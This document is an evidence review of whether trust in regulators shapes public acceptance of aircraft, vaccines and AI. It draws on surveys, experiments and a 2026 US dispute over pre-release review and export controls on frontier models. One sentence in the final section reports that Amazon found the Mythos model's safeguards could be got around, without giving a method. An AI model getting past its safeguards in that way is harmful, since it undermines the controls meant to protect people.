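The FAA had delegated much of the plane's certification work to Boeing's own employees, a long-standing practice. In September 2020 an investigation by the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. After the first crash, FAA analysts had estimated that without a fix the fleet might have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the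 software. The FAA had also misplaced its own trust in Boeing, which later admitted that two of its employees had deceived the agency about MCAS.

Other regulators had generally relied on the FAA's judgement of American aircraft, but after the Ethiopian crash they distrusted it enough to ground the 737 MAX before the FAA did. China grounded the plane the day after the crash, the European Union a day later, and the FAA on 13 March 2019. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors. European regulators carried out their own review and waited until January 2021.

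In December 2020 Congress tightened certification with a law that made the FAA approve the individual company employees who do safety work on its behalf, required manufacturers to disclose information about systems such as MCAS, and protected employees who report problems. The FAA responded faster when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 over Oregon in January 2024. It grounded 171 aircraft within a day and then limited Boeing's production.

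After being reminded of the crashes, 57 percent of Americans in a December 2020 Reuters/Ipsos poll said they were unlikely to fly on the Boeing 737 MAX. But airlines put the planes back into service, and Boeing delivered 387 more in 2023.

This does not show that trust has returned. O'Neill observed that people's actions are good evidence of trust only when they have a real choice. Most passengers choose a flight by price and time. They may not know the aircraft model, and the airline can change it on the day. Airlines have little choice either, because Airbus is the only other large manufacturer of comparable jets and already has years of orders to fill.

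Some people tried to avoid the 737 MAX when it was easy to do so. After the accident over Oregon, the travel site Kayak reported that use of its filter for excluding the plane rose fifteenfold, though from a low level. A frightened passenger who boards anyway because the next flight leaves tomorrow accepts the plane only in the sense of using it.

### What researchers know about repairing trust

Britain, Japan and the United States all changed how they regulate, but none of these cases cleanly tests whether reform restored trust. Prices, fuel shortages and actual safety also changed, and no part of any country stayed under the old regulator for comparison.

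Public health research provides little evidence on how trust is repaired. *Trust, trust repair, and public health* covers 194 quantitative studies, 40 of which tried to explain why people trust institutions or each other. Of those 40, only two concerned repairing trust, and one concerned maintaining it. Thirty-one of the 40 questioned people only once, so they could not track an individual's trust as it fell and recovered, and 26 used unvalidated measures of trust.

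The review left out case studies, so it would not include histories such as the recovery of HPV vaccination in Denmark and Ireland. It found that 14 of the 40 studies linked trust to how well people thought the government was performing. This fits the common-sense advice that an agency should do its job better, but the link may also arise because people who already trust a government rate its performance more generously. The review concludes that it is still uncertain which strategies work.

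Experiments give firmer evidence about one possible strategy, openness. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), Petersen, Bor and colleagues randomly varied how they described a vaccine to more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some read vague reassurances, such as that the vaccine was sufficiently effective or that its side effects were acceptable. Others read specific facts, which in some versions were unfavourable, such as that it was less effective than a flu vaccine.

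Telling people unfavourable facts about the vaccine made them less willing to have it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen explained that people who hesitate because of a stated drawback have a reason that a doctor can discuss with them, whereas people given only vague reassurance may suspect that the authorities are hiding something.

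Being open about risks and uncertainties need not put off people who already have doubts. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a British trial from April 2021 that compared a message designed to persuade people to have a COVID-19 vaccine with one that set out the vaccine's benefits, risks and uncertainties. Participants overall found the balanced message no less trustworthy, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy.

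### Acceptance now or trust later

An authority that admits a drawback may immediately lose some acceptance but gain trust that could help it later. Petersen and colleagues measured only immediate reactions, so they could not tell whether the extra trust would survive bad news.

*Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, came closer with a two-stage experiment on 2,165 people in Britain in December 2020. Participants read a manufacturer's estimate of how safe or how effective an imaginary COVID-19 vaccine was. Some saw a single figure and others saw a range around it. Later in the survey, everyone learned that the true figure was at the bad end of the range. For example, serious side effects turned out to affect six people in 10,000 rather than two.

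Giving the range at first did not make people less willing to have the vaccine. After the bad news about effectiveness, those who had seen the range were more willing than those who had seen only the single figure. The result for safety pointed the same way but could have been due to chance. Many participants were already keen on vaccination, and the bad news came minutes after the estimate. The study also measured belief in the figures and willingness to be vaccinated rather than trust in an authority.

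A calculation with invented figures shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that admitting a drawback lowers acceptance by 3 points today. If bad news comes later, acceptance will fall by 20 points among people whom the authority had reassured, but by only 12 among people it had warned. Giving both periods equal weight, openness is the better policy if the probability of bad news is above

3 ÷ (20 − 12) = 0.375,

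or three chances in eight. An agency that expects to run many campaigns can gain the 8 points more than once, so it should be open even when bad news is less likely. A minister who expects to have moved to another job by then bears the cost and leaves the benefit to a successor.

The 3-point figure may also be too high. Stedtnitz and colleagues point out that in the experiment by Petersen and colleagues, unfavourable facts reduced willingness barely more than vague reassurance did. An authority therefore loses very little by being open rather than vague. It loses more only in comparison with overstating how good the product is, which officials can't honestly do.

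If people turn down a vaccine because it is worse than the alternative, the loss of acceptance is not a harm, since they have made the kind of informed choice that O'Neill wanted to protect. The loss does serious harm when the product is much safer than going without it, because people may then fall ill after an accurate warning puts them off.

What regulators tell the public also has to be accurate. In 2025, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the CDC began telling Americans that a link between vaccines and autism could not be ruled out, although research has found none. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes a study of the effects of this change. The University of Erfurt, which took part in the study, reports that the CDC's message reduced people's willingness to be vaccinated and their trust in health authorities.

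## Trust in AI regulators and acceptance of AI

Few countries have a single AI regulator with a record to judge, so pollsters usually ask people whether they trust their country or their government to regulate AI. The answers mix expectations of future regulation with opinions of whoever is in power. They still bear more directly on the popular claim than most of the evidence on vaccines does, because the question is specifically about regulating AI.

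Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025) covers 25 countries. A median of 55 percent of adults trusted their country at least somewhat to regulate AI effectively, and 32 percent did not. Trust ranged from 22 percent in Greece to 89 percent in India, where 71 percent had a lot of trust.

In 19 of the 25 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were more concerned. The gap in Greece was 35 points, so at least 35 percent of excited Greeks trusted their country to regulate AI, well above the figure for Greeks overall. This pattern fits the causal-chain and associationist accounts equally well.

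In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were also more trusting than other people. Many respondents were therefore probably rating their government in general, since a change of ruling party would make some trusting respondents sceptical before any regulator had done anything.

### Trust and enthusiasm in different countries

Stanford HAI's AI Index includes a survey by the polling company Ipsos, which questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. On average, 54 percent trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The table compares trust in regulation, from Pew or Ipsos, with feelings towards AI products, from Stanford HAI's report of the Ipsos survey.

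| Country | Trust their country or government to regulate AI | Feelings about AI products |
|---|---|---|
| India | 89% (Pew) | Nervousness up 14 points in a year, excitement up 2 |
| Singapore | 81% (Ipsos) | More excited than nervous |
| Indonesia | 76% (Ipsos) | Among the most excited |
| Germany | About two-thirds or more (Pew) | European pattern: less excitement, more nervousness |
| Netherlands | About two-thirds or more (Pew) | European pattern: less excitement, more nervousness |
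| United States | 31% (Ipsos) | North American pattern: less excitement, more nervousness |

Singapore, Indonesia and the United States fit the claim that trust in regulators goes with acceptance of AI, but Germany and the Netherlands do not. Pew found trust in regulation in those two countries to be in the same range as in Indonesia, but Europeans are generally much less enthusiastic about AI than Indonesians. The share of Germans who think AI has more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points between 2022 and 2025, though it remained lower than in parts of Asia and Latin America. India also fits the claim poorly, because it had the highest trust in Pew's survey but the sharpest rise in nervousness in the Ipsos survey.

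Ipsos reports that 31 percent of Americans trust their government, the lowest share of any country it surveyed. Pew's American survey of February 2026 nearly agrees: 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, which leaves at most 33 percent who were confident. Pew's international survey is less comparable because it asks about the country instead of the government. An American who distrusts the administration but expects the courts or her state to keep AI companies in check could say yes to that question and no to the one from Ipsos.

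The wording also differs, with Ipsos asking about regulating AI "responsibly" and Pew about regulating it "effectively". A respondent could reasonably think that Congress means well but is too slow to be effective. Differences of about ten points between such polls don't need a deeper explanation.

### Confidence in regulation and in the government's own AI

In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, asked the same people about both regulation and AI. According to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), respondents rated their confidence that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes: better tailored services, lower costs, protection of personal data, human control of critical decisions, openness about how they use AI, and fair treatment. These ratings measure favourable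 attitudes only towards the government's own use of AI.

About 35 percent of people had no confidence in any of the six outcomes, and 22 percent were confident of five or six. People overall were more confident in AI's efficiency than in its fairness. Forty-three percent were confident of better services, but only 32 percent were confident that agencies would protect personal data.

The OECD then used a regression to find which people were confident of more outcomes, holding constant their country, education and many opinions of government. The table gives some of the results.

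| Comparison | Extra outcomes people are confident of, out of six |
|---|---|
| Expect the government to regulate new technologies appropriately | 0.75 |
| Could explain AI to others, compared with not knowing what it is | 0.74 |
| Expect the government to balance the interests of different generations | 0.40 |
| Expect the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions | 0.39 |
| Aged 18 to 29, compared with 50 and over | 0.35 |
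| Expect public agencies to use personal data only for legitimate purposes | 0.25 |
| Men, compared with women | 0.21 |

Trust in regulation was more strongly linked with optimism about AI than trust in the national government or the civil service. This is some of the best evidence that trust in regulators is linked with acceptance of AI, because the question is specifically about regulation and the analysis accounts for general trust in government.

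But the two questions overlap a good deal, because the one about regulation gives AI as its example of a new technology. Someone who says that the government will regulate AI appropriately, and then that the government's AI will protect personal data and treat people fairly, has nearly given the same answer twice. As the OECD acknowledges, the result for greenhouse gases also suggests that the survey partly measures a general faith in the government's ability to handle difficult problems.

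People who trusted their government were more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with high trust in public institutions were not consistently more optimistic than others. In Norway, for example, where trust in public institutions is usually high, more than 40 percent of people had low confidence in government use of AI.

In the countries at the extremes, expectations about regulation match attitudes toward AI in government. In Switzerland 60 percent of people expected the government to regulate new technologies appropriately, and in South Korea 54 percent did. The OECD singles out the same two countries for their positive expectations of AI in government. The figure was 33 percent in Estonia, 30 in Ireland, 28 in Slovakia and 26 in Latvia, and all four were among the countries where more than 40 percent had low confidence in government AI. Six countries from the ends of a ranking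 can make a pattern look stronger than it is, but these results at least suggest that asking about general trust in government is a poor substitute for asking about regulation.

### Less democratic countries accept AI more

Countries also differ in how democratic they are, which could explain both trust and enthusiasm. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compares the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy scores, which run from 0 to 10, with a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The survey asked how far people accepted or approved of the use of AI. It also measured trust in AI systems, which is different from trust in a regulator.

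More democratic countries accepted AI less. By itself, the democracy score accounted for 48.5 percent of the differences between countries in acceptance, and each extra point of democracy went with 0.133 points less acceptance. Once Kiss and Rosa-García had adjusted for age, education, national income, knowledge of AI and similar differences, the figure shrank to 0.046 points. For two countries five points apart on the democracy scale, the expected gap in acceptance therefore falls from

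5 × 0.133 = 0.67 to 5 × 0.046 = 0.23.

The smaller figure is still statistically distinguishable from zero, although its model estimates 11 coefficients from 47 countries, which is many for so small a sample. The pattern also held when Kiss and Rosa-García left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the current wave of AI could have affected them.

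They suggest that people who live with opaque government become used to unexplained decisions, or learn to defer to authority, and so object less to opaque AI systems. The study doesn't test these ideas. Another possibility is that people in authoritarian countries hesitate to tell a pollster that they dislike a technology their government promotes. Either way, a country's political system could raise both its reported trust in government regulation and its reported acceptance of AI, even if neither affected the other.

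The same thing may happen on a smaller scale in Europe. Kiss and Rosa-García cite a study of 4,004 people in eight European countries, in which respondents in "flawed" democracies trusted government bodies more and had a better opinion of AI than those in full democracies.

In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, more than 80 percent of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. The survey ran online, and its Nigerian respondents were unusually urban and well educated. Stanford HAI reports the opposite pattern for whole populations, with more adoption in richer countries. Comparisons of trust with AI use can therefore show a positive or a negative relationship, depending on the measure of use.

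### The American parties change places

In Pew's surveys in the United States, Republicans and Democrats switched places between 2024 and 2026 in how much they trusted the government to regulate AI. The president also changed between the two surveys. The table uses figures from Gottfried and colleagues, who count independents with the party they lean towards.

| Little or no confidence in | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
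|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively: Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| The government to regulate AI effectively: Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly: Republicans | 60% | 53% | −7 |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly: Democrats | 59% | 65% | +6 |

If trust in the regulator drives acceptance, then as Democrats lost confidence in the government, they should have become more worried about AI than Republicans. By September 2026 they were more worried. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. It found that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

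The poll measured the gap in concern only once, after trust had changed, so the gap could have existed before. Showing that concern followed trust would require a 2024 poll that asked the same question and found a smaller gap or none. National opinion on the pace of AI was steady during 2026. In February, Gottfried and colleagues found that 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, and in September AP-NORC found 64 percent.

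Several other things changed along with trust, or could explain the gap without it:

- The new administration had its own AI policy. A Democrat who disliked the policy had a reason to think AI was moving too fast, as well as a reason to distrust the government, without either opinion causing the other.
- The parties want different things from AI policy. Labow reports similar support in both for keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, but less agreement on limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries.
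- Answers about AI may partly be answers about the president. Only 31 percent of adults approved of how Donald Trump was dealing with AI.
- AI itself became more capable and more widely used. This affected everyone, so it cannot explain a gap between the parties unless they reacted to it differently.

The figures for companies help a little in sorting these out, because confidence in companies moved in the same directions as confidence in the government, though less. The parties moved 29 points apart in their confidence in the government (20 + 9) and 13 points apart in their confidence in companies (6 + 7). If people had changed their minds only about the government, confidence in companies should not have changed in either party. The shifts therefore probably reflected something broader than a judgement of the regulator, such as a feeling among Democrats that the AI companies and the administration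 were on the same side.

Pew could test the claim more directly because it surveys a standing panel and can question many of the same people again. The claim would gain support if Democrats who lost confidence in the government later became more worried about AI than Democrats who kept theirs. If both groups became equally worried, the change in trust would look like a side effect of partisanship.

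A change of president may also do little to raise trust among the many Americans who trust neither party on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republican Party more, and 39 percent said neither could do a good job.

### Using AI without trusting its regulator

Personal use of AI has grown in the United States while confidence in its regulation has fallen slightly. The rise in chatbot use from 33 to 49 percent between 2024 and 2026 is partly due to a change in Pew's question, but ChatGPT use also grew when the wording stayed the same. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 23 percent in 2024 and 34 percent in 2025.

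Although the published totals don't show how many users distrust the regulator, they do set a minimum. The 49 percent who used chatbots in 2026 and the 67 percent with little or no confidence in the government's regulation add up to more than everyone, so some people must belong to both groups:

49 + 67 − 100 = 16.

In 2026, at least 16 percent of adults, or about a third of users, were using chatbots without confidence in the regulator. If use is unrelated to trust, the figure was about 33 percent of adults, or two-thirds of users. The same minimum for 2024 works out to 33 + 62 − 100 = −5, so there could have been no such users that year.

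Trust in the companies doesn't explain the growth either. The share of Americans with little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59 percent in both years.

Usefulness is a better explanation. Three in ten adults (about 60 percent of chatbot users) said chatbots helped their productivity, and only one in 20 said chatbots hurt it. People also seem to separate what AI does for them from what it does to everyone. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16 percent expected a positive one. The figures were much closer for their own lives, at 31 percent negative and 23 percent positive.

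Starr's distinction between chosen and imposed risks may apply here. A student can ignore a chatbot's answer if she doubts it, but she can't opt out of AI's effects on the job market she is about to enter. Young adults show the contrast most clearly. Those under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society, at 48 percent compared with 37 percent of those aged 50 and over, but people under 50 were twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT.

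People can become regular users of AI without ever deciding to accept it, as with GM food in American shops. Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, and 60 percent of Americans said they read them, while another 10 percent weren't sure whether they did. Among employed adults, 38 percent used chatbots for tasks at work, where a manager may have decided that they should use them.

Trust may still affect use, and chatbots might have spread faster if Americans had trusted the government to regulate them. But tens of millions of people started using AI while that trust was low and falling, so a forecast of adoption based on trust in the regulator would have been badly wrong.

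### Trust in government and support for strict rules

Trust in regulators may even reduce the fourth kind of acceptance, support for permissive policy. A person who trusts the government to regulate AI might be relaxed about AI, but she might also want the government to regulate it because she expects the job to be done well. Someone who distrusts the government might see no point in giving new powers to people he considers incompetent.

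*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* tested the relationship between trust and acceptance of AI using answers from 1,098 American adults in 2023. One scale measured support for slowing down AI development. Another measured support for banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient machines. The measure of trust in government combined general trust with a belief that governments have the power to regulate AI.

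People who trusted the government more wanted stricter AI policy. With trust in AI companies, trust in AI systems, age, politics and other differences held constant, each additional standard deviation of trust in government was associated with 0.23 standard deviations more support for slowing AI down and 0.20 more support for bans. Support was lower among people who trusted AI companies more (−0.27 for slowing AI down and −0.11 for bans) and among people who trusted AI systems more (−0.37 and −0.39).

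The result depends heavily on the phrase "held constant". People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies (a correlation of 0.50) and AI systems (0.39), and those kinds of trust go with wanting less regulation. Adding up the direct and indirect parts gives the simple correlation between trust in government and support for slowing AI down:

0.23 + (0.50 × −0.27) + (0.39 × −0.37) = 0.23 − 0.14 − 0.14 = −0.05.

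The two tendencies cancel out almost exactly, so trust in government alone barely predicts whether someone wants AI slowed down. Among people who trust AI companies and their products equally, those who trust the government more are somewhat more likely to want stricter rules.

Perceived risk predicted support for slowing or banning AI much more strongly than trust in government did. When the analysis included people's belief that AI could harm them, harm the country or cause human extinction, each standard deviation of perceived risk was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI and 0.59 more for bans. The figures for trust in government dropped to 0.16 and 0.12. Adding perceived risk raised the share of variation in opinion that the model explained from 28 to 46 percent for slowing AI, and from 20 to 46 percent for bans.

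This finding is nearly the opposite of the popular claim, at least for policy. However, it concerns how dangerous people think AI is, not how dangerous it is. One would also expect people who think AI might cause extinction to want to ban the kind most likely to cause it. The survey dates from 2023, when few people had used a chatbot for long.

A larger and more recent survey, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found no significant link between trust in government and support for regulating AI. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States whether AI requires regulation at all, a milder question than whether to ban it. Support was strong in every country, and higher among people who saw AI as risky or knew more about it. Trust in technology companies was not significantly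 linked to support either.

If anything, demand for regulation seems higher in countries where trust is low. Support for regulating AI was among the highest in the United States, where Ipsos found the least trust in the government to do it. Support was lowest in India and South Africa, where Pew found that most people trusted their country to regulate AI. But China doesn't fit this pattern, since support was high there too, and seven countries are too few to establish one.

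*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* cites research from Singapore which found that people's acceptance of autonomous systems was related to both the risk they perceived and their trust in the government to regulate those systems. This finding is compatible with the earlier one, because people who trust the regulator may be more willing both to see the technology used and to let the regulator restrict it. Whether that counts as more or less acceptance depends on whether the researcher measures support for using the technology or for restricting it.

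### What experiments have varied

Most research on public attitudes to AI can't show cause and effect. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications on the subject. Nearly 60 percent relied on surveys and 12.4 percent on survey experiments. The review notes that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in AI itself. For example, a patient may trust an AI diagnosis because she trusts the hospital that uses it. The review also found almost no research on attitudes to artificial general intelligence, so most of the evidence concerns more ordinary systems.

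The experiment that comes closest to testing oversight took place in Britain. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave 1,198 people short descriptions of how the state handles tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions. Each person read one description for each of the three tasks, and chance determined which version they saw:

- Officials do the work, as they do now.
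- AI does routine parts of the work and brings benefits such as greater efficiency.
- AI brings the same benefits, but the government comes to depend on it and loses its own expertise.
- AI brings the same benefits, but people can't fully challenge its decisions.
- AI brings the same benefits, but nobody can properly see how it reaches its decisions.

The team preregistered its hypotheses and analysis. After each description, participants rated how much they trusted the government and how strongly they felt that people were losing control over important decisions. They also said whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount.

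Reading only about the benefits raised trust in the government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also made people feel somewhat less in control. On a seven-point scale, the sense of losing control rose from 4.14 to about 4.50. Being told that people couldn't fully challenge the AI's decisions took it to 5.36, so the extra paragraph of bad news added roughly another

5.36 − 4.50 = 0.86 points.

The other two warnings had nearly the same effect. Compared with the version in which officials did the work, all three raised the sense of lost control by 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations, a very large effect for a survey experiment, and reduced trust in the government. Between 66 and 71 percent of the people who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

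These results show that weak safeguards can reduce acceptance of AI even when its benefits stay the same. People were much less willing to accept AI described as lacking an effective right of appeal, which a regulator or court can provide. News of the same problem would probably have smaller effects in ordinary life, because participants read an explicit warning for at least 30 seconds and answered straight away. No version described AI with a strong right of appeal or an independent inspector, so the experiment doesn't show whether good safeguards would increase acceptance.

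It also provided evidence against a simple version of the causal-chain account, in which trust comes first. Participants read randomly assigned information about the technology, and their trust in the government rose when AI seemed useful and fell when it seemed uncontrollable. At least some of the correlation between trust and acceptance in ordinary surveys may arise this way. In these examples, however, the government was using the AI itself, and people might be slower to blame a regulator for a product that a company sells.

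Other experiments have varied the technology or the form of regulation. In spring 2024, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, had 1,491 American adults read about advances in language, medicine and dating. Half the experimental conditions described AI advances, such as a program that detects cervical cancer from images, and the other half described scientific advances without AI. People trusted the AI advances less in all three areas, with the smallest gap in medicine and the largest in dating.

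Differences in how excited people felt best explained the difference in trust in medicine, while differences in how much benefit to society they saw best explained it in dating. Someone who believes the claim might see the small gap in medicine, the most tightly regulated of the three areas, as a sign that oversight reassures people, but the study gives that explanation less support. The experiment didn't mention regulators, so it can't show whether people had them in mind.

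Lundgren and Tallberg's survey included a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between pairs of proposals whose features varied at random. Each proposal prioritised either safety or innovation, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it favoured safety. Whether a government or a company was in charge mattered only about a quarter as much.

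That small average combines different results across countries. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments to be in charge, Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Unlike the other two experiments, Lundgren and Tallberg's varied who regulates. But it measured which set of rules people preferred, and someone can prefer government rules to company rules while disliking AI equally under both.

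None of the three experiments changed how competent or honest a regulator appeared and then measured acceptance of the same AI system. A study could fill this gap by describing the same medical chatbot to all participants, but telling half that the agency that approved it had caught a dangerous fault in an earlier product, and the other half that the agency had missed one.

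## How far the comparison with AI holds, and what makes deployment legitimate

As with vaccines and GM food, hardly anyone who uses AI can check whether it is safe. The public also disagrees with the experts. In surveys that Pew Research Center published in April 2025, 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of adults in general.

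The two groups agree on regulation, though. In the same surveys, 56 percent of experts and 58 percent of adults worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Some prominent researchers are also as frightened of AI as worried members of the public are, whereas very few share the fear of the measles vaccine. An AI regulator therefore has no scientific consensus it could use to reassure people.

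### Where AI differs from vaccines and GM food

Researchers could estimate that the Dengvaxia vaccine would prevent about 18 hospital admissions for each one it caused. Nobody can give a comparable figure for a general-purpose AI model, so governments use substitutes, such as the amount of computing used to train it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes this measure as a screen rather than a definition of risk, because developers can stay just under a threshold, and further training that takes little computing can make a model more capable without crossing it. Even insurers are reluctant to price this risk. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, reports that major insurers want to exclude AI from corporate policies.

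The lack of a risk figure for advanced AI probably weakens the effect of trust. Pauer and colleagues did not find that people rely more on trust when they know less. Sjöberg's argument suggests that trust matters less to people who doubt that anyone understands a technology, and with AI that doubt is reasonable. Without a risk figure, nobody can test whether trust matters more than actual risk for advanced AI as a whole.

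AI also has far more uses than any vaccine. The same model can draft a letter, advise on a rash and find flaws in a bank's software, and people judge these uses separately. The British news site TechRound describes a poll of more than 2,000 adults for Nesta, an innovation charity, in which 38 percent supported AI in the National Health Service, 29 percent in social care and 28 percent in policing. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people preferred government to company control of AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between the two for AI at work.

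This variety counts against the claim, because one level of trust in an AI regulator can't explain why the same person welcomes AI in a hospital and objects to it in a police station. The variety could also make a failure more damaging. Filipinos who lost faith in Dengvaxia came to doubt unrelated vaccines. A fault in one AI product may be a better reason to doubt others than Dengvaxia was, because many AI products run on the same model.

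A parent can usually decline a vaccine, and a shopper can read a label where there is one, but a job applicant may never learn that software rejected her. Her risk is imposed, in Starr's sense. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who expected AI to affect them personally more strongly preferred safety to innovation. Someone who can't avoid a danger has more reason to care who controls it, so the claim is more plausible here for toleration and policy support. It is less plausible for personal use, since people may end up using AI whatever they think of its regulator.

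The last difference is that many countries have no single AI regulator to trust. In the United States, three agencies test advanced models for their hacking abilities, the Commerce Department controls exports, and the Director of National Intelligence chairs the president's AI task force. Survey answers about AI regulation partly reflect opinions of the president, so they may understate the effect of trust in the regulator. The link between trust and acceptance could grow stronger once people have an agency with a record to judge.

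The pattern seen with vaccines and food does not carry over to personal use of AI, at least in the United States. It is most plausible for AI that people can't avoid, where there is the least evidence.

### Four sources of legitimacy

People who can't refuse a technology may ask not only whether its overseer is competent, but also what right anyone had to impose it on them. That is a question about legitimacy, which has four main sources:

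- Lawful authority. A constitution or a statute gives the decision-maker this particular power.
- Fair procedure. The rules are public and the same for everyone, and a company or citizen who loses gets reasons and can appeal to someone independent.
- A say for those affected, through elections, consultations or a seat on the body that decides.
- Good results. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished government by the people from government for the people, and argued that a decision can draw legitimacy from solving a problem well, as well as from public participation.

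The sources can conflict. An official who withdraws a dangerous product overnight may get a good result by skipping the consultation.

The best-known evidence that procedure matters to ordinary people comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts, and about half of them again a year later. Their view of the authorities' legitimacy depended more on whether they thought the procedure was fair than on whether they had won. But these people had met a police officer or a judge, and few people will meet an AI regulator, so procedure may have less influence on how the public sees AI regulators.

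Legitimacy and trust can each exist without the other. In autumn 2020 the Food and Drug Administration had authority from Congress and published its standard for COVID-19 vaccines in advance, but most Americans feared that it would give in to political pressure. Trust existed without legitimacy among people reassured by the public meeting that Japan's nuclear regulator tried to rig in 2007.

Acceptance is also separate from legitimacy. In November 2021, 62 percent of Swiss voters upheld the law behind the country's COVID-19 certificates. A voter on the losing side could dislike the certificates and still recognise that the country had decided the matter properly. In Abbottabad, by contrast, families accepted hepatitis B vaccinations from the CIA's fake campaign, although the Pakistani health authorities had never agreed to it.

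### The United States in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which called for a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models. According to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, three agencies had 60 days to design the framework, develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to be covered. The framework was to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

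Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, its publicly available version. According to Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the directive was aimed at foreign users, but Anthropic had to withdraw both models from everyone until 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

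Adam Conner argues against these steps in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step amounts to licensing, he says, but together they do, because a company that has just seen a rival lose its two best models will treat a request as an order. The think tank opposes the administration on most issues, but on this one some on the free-market right agree with it.

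The legal authority is doubtful. An analysis in Just Security argued that the president could not have imposed mandatory licensing without a statute, and that the courts would soon have blocked any attempt. The Commerce Department instead used export rules, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it. An essay for the Harvard Law Review called these rules a strained fit, because the answers a model will give next week do not exist yet, and the department had itself held that potential access is not a release. The department could in theory have added the models to its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, came from a Biden-era rule that it had rescinded in May 2025.

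The government has some legal basis for its action against Mythos. Congress gave it wide powers over exports in 2018, and Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But the 2018 act also exempts most such decisions from the usual court review, so a company that thinks the department has exceeded its powers can't easily challenge the decision in court.

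The procedure was worse. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the June decision apparently followed a report from Amazon that someone could get around the model's safeguards, and was not based on formal tests or agreed thresholds. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was acting against a danger or an opponent. Adam Thierer raised the same worry about "politically unfavored actors" in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). He may be wrong about the motive, but the motive would have mattered less under published rules.

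The administration finished the framework around the start of August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement in September.

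The government found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and withheld all of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). An official list shows that one was the seven-page framework itself and another was a draft order that the government cited as its record of the legal authority for the scheme. The other 28 were messages telling AI companies which of their customers could use a model before its release. The government argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security and reveal confidential customer lists.

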